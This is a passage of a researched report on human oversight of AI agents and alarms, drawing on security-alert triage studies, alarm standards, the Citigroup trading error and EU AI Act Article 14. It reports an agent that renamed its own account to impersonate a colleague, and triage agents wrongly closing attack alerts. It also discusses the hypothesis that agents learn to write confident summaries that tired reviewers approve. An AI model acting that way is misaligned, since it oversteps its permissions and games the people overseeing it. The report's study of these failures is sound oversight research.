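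Only one of the datasets recorded the ordinary activity of a real company, and some of the others came in pairs from the same simulated attack, so the test on "unseen" data is easier than it sounds. A method that looks for clusters will also tend to rank a lone alert low. It would rank the alerts from the shop's faulty release high, because memory, delay and retry alerts would arrive together. But a leaked password might set off just one alert, so the most serious types of alert need to reach a person regardless of their rank.

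### Exclusions that nobody removes

The usual way to fix a noisy rule is to add an exclusion, which stops the rule from raising alerts in a circumstance known to be harmless. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced such exclusions over nine years in SigmaHQ, a public collection of security detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up narrower and 37 wider. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years.

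These counts come from a program that compared successive versions of each rule. A manual check found that about 83% of the additions it detected were real. The collection also differs from any company's working configuration, but organisations that install the rules unedited inherit the exclusions.

An old exclusion isn't necessarily a bad one, since a backup program that was harmless in 2022 may still be harmless. But exclusions lasted about as long on rules that were the only cover for a type of attack as on rules with others behind them. This is more worrying, because it gives no sign that maintainers look harder at the exclusions that matter most. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest, but did not test, that this happens because people review a rule when it fires, and an exclusion prevents the firing that would have prompted a review. The maintainers of one rule excluded two whole program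 folders and left a note asking users to substitute the exact programs they needed, but the broad exclusion was still there three and a half years later.

A useless exclusion with no expiry date stays in place until somebody goes looking for it, because nothing prompts a review. An expiry date makes the exclusion lapse automatically. If the rule then fires again on the harmless event, someone can renew the exclusion with fresh evidence. If the rule doesn't fire, the exclusion was no longer needed.

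A team of the shop's size would have time for this work. Suppose its engineers add five exclusions a month. At SigmaHQ's survival rate, about 161 of the 180 added over three years would still be in force. Renewing each one twice a year, at ten minutes per renewal, would take 54 hours a year, or about an hour a week. Engineers may renew exclusions by reflex, as they do when approving prompts. Staggering the renewal dates and showing what each exclusion had silenced since its last renewal would help. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran propose expiry or review dates as a remedy but have not tried them.

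### AI that triages alerts first

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2025) describes a typical workflow. A fixed query first summarises the activity around the alert. One call to a language model then chooses further searches from a short menu, a second summarises the results, and a third gives a verdict of malicious, benign, uncertain or "requires further investigation". The last verdict sends the case through again, for at most two passes. In a test based on one invented alert and two half-hour stretches of logs, the same models were more accurate with the workflow than without it. Its obvious weak point is that the model giving the verdict reads only the summary. If the summary leaves out the decisive log line, the verdict will be wrong and nobody will be able to tell why from reading it.

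Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, measured misses on a larger scale. They gave five common agent designs 1,247 alerts from a simulated company, 225 of them caused by an attack, and let each agent search the company's records before it closed or escalated an alert. All five used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The simplest design, which made a few searches and answered in one pass, missed 40% of the attack alerts. The other four did more computation but missed more, and the worst missed 70%.

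The agents tended to treat an empty search as a sign that an alert was harmless. One design closed 99% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing and 30% when at least one search found something. But an empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong name or the wrong hour. Asking agents to review their own decisions introduced more errors than it fixed. In one design, self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. In another, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

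Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that separates these jobs. One agent gathers evidence and proposes a verdict. A second agent, which can see the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, challenges that verdict. A judge decides between them or orders another round, and can close an alert only after finding positive evidence that it is harmless or after a thorough search. This system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people. The judge corrected 31 of the proposed verdicts and didn't change any correct verdict to a wrong one.

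The 18.4% looks high only because attacks made up 18% of the sample. The system wrongly escalated about 1.2% of harmless alerts. At that rate, it would escalate fewer than 300 of the 24,000 daily alerts at the Illinois supercomputing centre, where about one alert in 10,000 was linked to a successful attack. Nine people could read those, but under 1% would be real attacks.

The 3.1% may not hold elsewhere, for two reasons. Tsegai and colleagues designed the system around failures they had seen on these same alerts, and the attack was easy to recognise in hindsight. Two rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so escalating everything from those rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts without a false alarm. Picking those rules takes hindsight, but ranking alerts by severity does not. Uetz and colleagues found that severity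 alone nearly always ranked true alerts above false ones among host alerts from the same simulated attack. A triage agent should have to beat such a ranking before anyone pays for it.

Using a language model to choose which alerts to review doesn't always help. *CT0* (2026), which presents a language model for security work, reports a test on 1.6 million alerts in which the model could keep a quarter of the alert groups for review. The model kept 6.0% of the groups linked to attacks, while a random quarter would have kept about 25% and ranking groups by number of alerts kept 42.4%. The model saw only alert names and rough counts, so the result applies more to triage without investigation than to agents that can search.

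Other studies don't report a miss rate. One of them, *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025), describes a team of agents that escalates an alert if any of its specialised checks flags it. The team had a reported false-positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools. It took a median of 152 seconds per alert, while the single agent took 45. The paper's definition of a false positive is unclear and might describe alerts that the system wrongly closed. Four of the seven authors work for a security vendor.

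Ndichu and colleagues conclude in their survey that "algorithmic progress has outpaced operational validation". Only nine of their 87 core studies used real operational data or a working deployment, and only one tested a method in more than one environment. One of the nine, which shares some authors with the survey, reports a recall of 99.6% for highly critical alerts at a single organisation, so good results in real use are possible. To make such claims comparable, the survey proposes measuring how much a tool shortens the queue at a fixed miss rate, such as 2%. The shop's agent shortens the queue by 66% but wrongly closes 5% of the correct flags, so it does not meet that 2% rate.

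### Deciding before seeing the answer

If an engineer writes down a diagnosis before reading the agent's, any disagreement becomes visible. The low error rates in the aircraft and intensive-care experiments are consistent with this practice helping, but they don't prove that answering first was the cause. A 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues provides more direct evidence. It tested three ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice, including asking for their own answer first. As a group, the three methods reduced acceptance of wrong advice compared with simply showing an explanation, although people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best.

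That dislike matters because engineers who resent a step will bypass it. Deciding first also takes time, and it can anchor people to a bad first guess, so that they reject correct advice. Deciding first suits a choice about deleting data better than a restart during an outage. A one-line answer to "what do you think caused this?" may be enough.

### Planted test errors

Airports insert images of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and then tell screeners whether they caught the fake. A team can do the same with approval requests, as Anthropic did when it displayed dangerous commands that would not run.

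Planted errors may improve attention as well as measure it. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching artificial baggage images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. Planting errors works against this effect by making bad cases more common, so recall may fall when a team stops planting them.

A reviewer may dismiss a real emergency as another planted test, or learn to recognise the tests by their style. The tests also take up attention, so they have to count towards the reviewer's workload.

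### Rotation and irreversible actions

Changing reviewers regularly should help if people tire, though the case for it is mostly common sense. Even if tiredness caused the whole decline in Anthropic's experiment, perfect rotation would only have kept testers at their early rate of blocking about 17% of dangerous commands. Rotation also has a drawback during an incident, because each new reviewer has to learn what the agent has already tried.

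Reserving review for irreversible actions directly reduces the number of reviews people have to do. It also follows from the cost rule, since a missed error does the most harm when the action can't be undone. It is less certain that people will put the attention they save into the remaining reviews, since removing routine prompts did not make Yan's participants any stricter.

It is also easy to misjudge whether an action is reversible. An action counts as reversible only if someone can undo its effects outside the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that was supposed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for a file location. The agent instead renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. Returning the agent to an earlier state would not have restored the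 account's name. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of 95 failed runs. In 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

### A review policy for the shop's on-call agent

The policy below is for the agent that monitors the payment service. Its rules are suggestions, and the last column gives the kind of support each one has. Legal duties may require more.

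| Part | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Record every flag, proposal, block and closure, the evidence behind it, searches that found nothing, and every change outside the agent | Failure analysis, judgment |
| Block | Stop anything outside a written scope that names the services, owner and environment. Always stop deletion of customer data and changes to access rights | Experiments for the written scope, judgment for the list |
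| Run without asking | Allow one restart or one return to the previous release per incident, with a check afterwards | Judgment |
| Send to a person at once | Red flags, a second attempt at the same repair, and irreversible actions within the scope | Experiments for graded alarms, judgment for the rest |
| Send to a person next morning | Amber flags and every alert the agent closed | Judgment |
| Ask first | Before an irreversible action, the engineer writes a one-line diagnosis and then sees the agent's | Experiments |
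| Exclusions | Each one expires after six months | Field data for the problem, judgment for the remedy |
| Daily limit | 12 urgent items per reviewer, including one planted test | Judgment |

The log should include the evidence as well as the decisions because agents often have the facts and don't use them. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the fault. A language model labelled the runs, and the sample contained only failures, so it excludes any run that a flag saved. The results still suggest giving the record to a separate checker while the agent is working, and making someone responsible for each flag.

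The rule about second attempts would have caught the shop's original mistake. If memory fills up again after the first restart, the agent can't just restart the servers again. An engineer sees that the first repair did not last and has a reason to look for the release that caused the problem.

The limit of 12 comes from a time estimate. The shop gets about eight flags a day, and the agent passes on nearly three, which take half an hour at ten minutes each. Eight requests for irreversible actions and one planted test, at about four minutes each, add a little over half an hour. The separate morning list has about five closures a day, few enough for someone to read them all, whereas a security centre would have to sample its closures.

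When requests reach the limit, the agent should pause work that isn't urgent, and a second engineer should take any further red flags. The agent must not approve the overflow automatically. Removing the limit wouldn't make the shop safer either. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) calculates the effect of sending every alert, instead of about an eighth of them, to an analyst who recognises 90% of real attacks. False alarms fell from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection also fell from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the analyst could now dismiss any attack. For the same reason, a red flag should pause any release in progress without waiting for the engineer to agree.

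The shop should decide in advance which results would change the policy. Setting these thresholds takes judgment, but writing them down makes it harder to explain away a bad month.

| Measurement | Trigger | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Planted requests that reviewers approve | 7 or more of 30 | Lower the daily limit and rewrite the prompts |
| Correct flags that the agent closes | More than 2% of those found | Send that type of alert straight to a person |
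| Precision of red flags | Below half of the last 20 | Raise the threshold for red |
| Amber flags unread after a day | More than a fifth | Remove or combine the noisiest types |
| Days on which the limit is reached | 3 in two weeks | Slow the agent or add a reviewer |

A small shop that plants one test a day can usually detect a large drop in reviewers' accuracy with the first trigger, which goes off when they approve seven or more of 30 bad requests in a month. If reviewers catch 90% of bad requests on average, the trigger will go off by chance in only about 3% of months. If they catch 70%, it will go off in 84% of months. If they catch 80%, it will go off in only 39%, so a moderate decline could last for months before anyone noticed.

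Loosening a rule needs more evidence than tightening one, because harm is rare. Suppose the agent has made 300 restarts without damage, and the team considers allowing two per incident instead of one. The true rate of harm could still be as high as 1%. Those 300 were also all first restarts, so they are weaker evidence about second restarts, which happen only when the first has failed to fix the fault.

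## What do standards and laws require?

The shop set its own limit of 12 urgent items a day. Refineries and chemical plants can consult published standards that define an alarm and suggest how many one operator can handle. Financial regulators and the EU's AI Act impose binding but more general duties, so each organisation has to work out what they mean for a particular warning or approval prompt.

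### Alarm limits in process plants

Plant engineers mainly use three documents. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), usually called EEMUA 191, is the fourth edition of a guide from a UK-based association of equipment users. ISA-18.2 is an American standard and IEC 62682 an international one. Both standards define an alarm as a sound or visible signal that tells an operator about a malfunction or abnormal condition that needs a timely response. An event that needs no action from the operator belongs in a log or on a status display. Under this definition, the shop's red flags are alarms, but its amber ones, which can wait until morning, are not. *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024), from the oil and gas producers' association IOGP, lists alarm overload, nuisance alarms and the lack of a clear line between alarms and status changes among the main problems on wells.

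All three documents put the most an operator can manage at a long-term average of about 12 new alarms an hour, according to Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers*. Under ISA-18.2, half that rate is very likely to be acceptable. One developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained of having to approve an agent's request every ten seconds, which is 360 an hour. The comparison is loose, because a prompt may take seconds to read while a plant alarm may require a change to the process. The limit of 12 an hour wouldn't work for the shop either, because each flag there takes ten minutes to investigate, so one hour's flags would take two hours.

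The evidence for the number is weak. Emerson, which sells control systems, says the targets are based largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees that wrote the documents, and suggests using them as a starting point. That experience is useful, but it can't show that operators cope with 12 alarms an hour and fail at 15.

An average also hides bursts of alarms. A plant with 288 alarms in one hour and none in the next 23 averages 12 an hour. ISA-18.2 therefore measures alarm floods separately. It defines a flood as more than ten alarms reaching an operator within ten minutes, and suggests that floods should take up less than 1% of the time. In the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms.

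Neither measure counts misses, so a plant could meet both targets by deleting useful alarms. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) warns that following EEMUA 191 may mean cutting alarms by an order of magnitude, and that organisations struggle to do so while keeping operators aware of the plant's condition.

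A review called rationalisation guards against cutting alarms carelessly. For each proposed alarm, a team records what would happen if the operator ignored it, what the operator should do, and how much time they would have. The team then sets the alarm's limit and priority, and rejects any alarm that has no useful response. If the shop's memory would fill within a minute of the alarm, no engineer could respond in time, so the shop would need an automatic response.

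After that, the plant tracks its alarm rates, its most frequent alarms and those that stay on for more than a day. Operators can temporarily silence, or "shelve", a nuisance alarm, but the system restores it after a set time. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's untested proposal to give security exclusions expiry dates resembles this practice.

None of these documents is a law. But the UK safety regulator, HSE, lists the British edition of IEC 62682 as relevant good practice in its guidance *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, so a UK site that ignores the standard may have to justify its own approach to an inspector.

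### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity box instead of the value box, creating a $444 billion basket of orders. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), each reconstructed what happened next in a *Final Notice* (2024).

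The trader checked one field that should have shown the basket's value. A price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected to see. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible unless the trader scrolled down. Of these, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and 646 were soft. The pop-up offered two buttons, "Cancel all" and "Override soft warnings", and the trader clicked the second without scrolling through the list. The soft warning about the basket's total value didn't give the total, because market data were missing. A final box showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, nearly 3,400 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked OK.

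The hard blocks applied to single orders above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The table shows how much these blocks and the later automatic controls stopped.

| Control | Orders stopped | Value stopped | Orders left | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any control | – | – | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248 billion | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejection for missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion | 284 | $189 billion |
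| Suspension during trading | 242 | $163 billion | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes before the trader cancelled the rest. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The fines were for more than a bad pop-up, since the PRA's covered four years of weak trading controls that it had repeatedly warned the firm about.

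Reading every warning would have meant going through 40 screens, most of them repeating the same few messages for different shares. One line with the correct total would have been more useful. The intended sale was also too small to trigger either soft limit on value, so the pop-up itself was a clue that something was wrong, but only to someone who rarely saw one.

The FCA puts more weight on the lack of a hard block. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard limit on the total value of a basket since 2013, and the FCA concluded that one in London would have cancelled every order. Citigroup added a $4 billion limit in London 11 days after the error and cut the limit for a single order from $2 billion to $250 million. But $4 billion is 69 times what the trader meant to sell. A basket 50 times the intended size would fall under that limit, so stopping it could still depend on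 a warning.

The later checks failed in ways that resemble the problems with security alerts. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, Citigroup raised the price move that would suspend trading in a share from 5% to 15%, and it didn't review the setting again until after the error. A desk covering for absent colleagues did not escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and the team raised the problem by email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. According to the PRA, Citigroup's review of a smaller loss in 2018 had found that alerts needed to be ranked by order size.

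The rules that Citigroup broke require firms to have effective systems and controls that suit their business. Rules this general can cover designs that nobody foresaw, but they set no numerical standard for a firm's pop-up alerts.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's main rule on human oversight of AI is similarly general. Its current text is in *Article 14*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the AI Act. The rule applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, and to some AI in products such as medical devices. The shop's on-call agent probably falls outside these categories.

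Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people assigned to oversee it to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the article explicitly calls automation bias;
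- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

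Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. It does not require a person to approve every action, which leaves room for reviewing some decisions afterwards. The article doesn't mention alert fatigue or workload. The trial with AI-trained doctors in Pakistan suggests that awareness of automation bias may not be enough to resist it.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not change the wording of Article 14. Its stated reasons for the postponement include delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national bodies to assess compliance. Systems already on the market by those dates will be covered only if their design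 changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

### Turning the duty into a test

A regulator can easily check whether a system has a stop button, but it is much harder to check whether people oversee the system effectively. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats the definition of "effective" as an unsolved problem for compliance testing.

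The most relevant standard is still a draft. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German standards body's edition of prEN 18229-3, a proposed European standard on human oversight. It has clauses on reaction times, overload, interventions triggered by alerts, and testing for automation bias, so it covers some of what Article 14 leaves out. DIN published the draft in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. If the EU adopts the final version as a harmonised standard, a provider that follows it will be legally presumed to comply. The standard is not specific to any sector, according to the scope statement in BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, so a single limit like 12 alarms an hour would be hard to justify. An international document, DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was also a draft when its comment period ended in February 2026.

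The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, is not legally binding. It advises providers to include a "forced error mode" that shows overseers wrong output to test whether they trust the system too much. It also recommends assessing people after training instead of assuming they have learned the material.

Automation bias is hard to prove with real cases because nobody may know the right answer. Planted errors avoid this problem. The test must also include correct output, to identify reviewers who reject everything, and some reviewers must judge the same cases without the system. The results will still be imprecise unless the test is large. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate could be from about 78% to 97%.

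### Should the law require human oversight?

Supporters of mandatory oversight want someone accountable who has the power to stop the system. AESIA argues that an organisation can't transfer control to AI completely, because people remain responsible for what it does. The Citigroup case gives this argument some support. The trader stopped the sale, which neither monitoring team had done, while $24.6 billion of orders could still trade.

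But the same trader had clicked through two warnings 14 minutes earlier. The difference was probably the information on the screen. The trader opened a risk report expecting the desk to have about $1.1 billion of exposure to a rise in shares, and saw $800 million of exposure in the opposite direction, which was growing quickly. The power to stop a system is useful only if the overseer gets a clear sign of a problem early enough to act.

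In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people can't reliably provide the oversight they require. In his view, requiring oversight can then do harm, because it makes a flawed algorithm seem safe and lets officials and vendors shift the blame to the people overseeing it. He would require a public agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to approve it.

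Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that governance rules list what overseers must be able to do but hardly address whether people can realistically do it at each decision. They also argue that supervising an agent weakens the skills needed to supervise it, because people who rarely do the work themselves lose practice and lose track of what the agent is doing. If developers then train agents on people's approvals, the agents could learn from tired reviewers to write confident summaries that are easy to approve.

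Several experiments have shown people approving bad requests, but the evidence that supervision erodes skill is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' own accounts and on a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a very different task from supervising an agent. The training loop is a plausible risk, but they did not observe it.

They argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise one step of a plan that is already under way. People may also become less careful over time, as a third of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they had.

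Automated checks may do the job better than people, as Anthropic's permission gate did in the comparison with human testers. This stronger objection is a good reason to use a gate, and Article 14 does not prevent a provider from using one and reserving people for fewer decisions. Someone still has to choose the gate's rules and answer for its misses, and that person needs to be able to change or stop the gate.

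Mitchell and colleagues consider human oversight necessary because nobody can test every sequence of actions an agent might take, and they want developers and employers to design for the overseer's limits. Their recommendations include planted errors, rotation, regular practice without AI, an end to productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and a rule that nobody who benefits from an approval should give it. At Citigroup, the trader who entered the basket also overrode the warnings about it.

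Mitchell and colleagues warn that testing overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can stop being useful once it becomes a target. If a bank paid its loan officers for each planted error they caught, they might start rejecting good applications too.

A duty to test also has little effect unless a poor result has consequences. Suppose the bank's officers miss half the planted errors in an AI system's credit assessments. A second reviewer would help, but not much if the same plausible explanations misled both. The bank could instead set hard limits on what the system may approve, as Citigroup did for its baskets, or stop using the system for the cases in which its officers miss the most errors. Green's proposal would require evidence of how well people catch errors before the system went into use. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, but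 doesn't specify how many errors they may miss.
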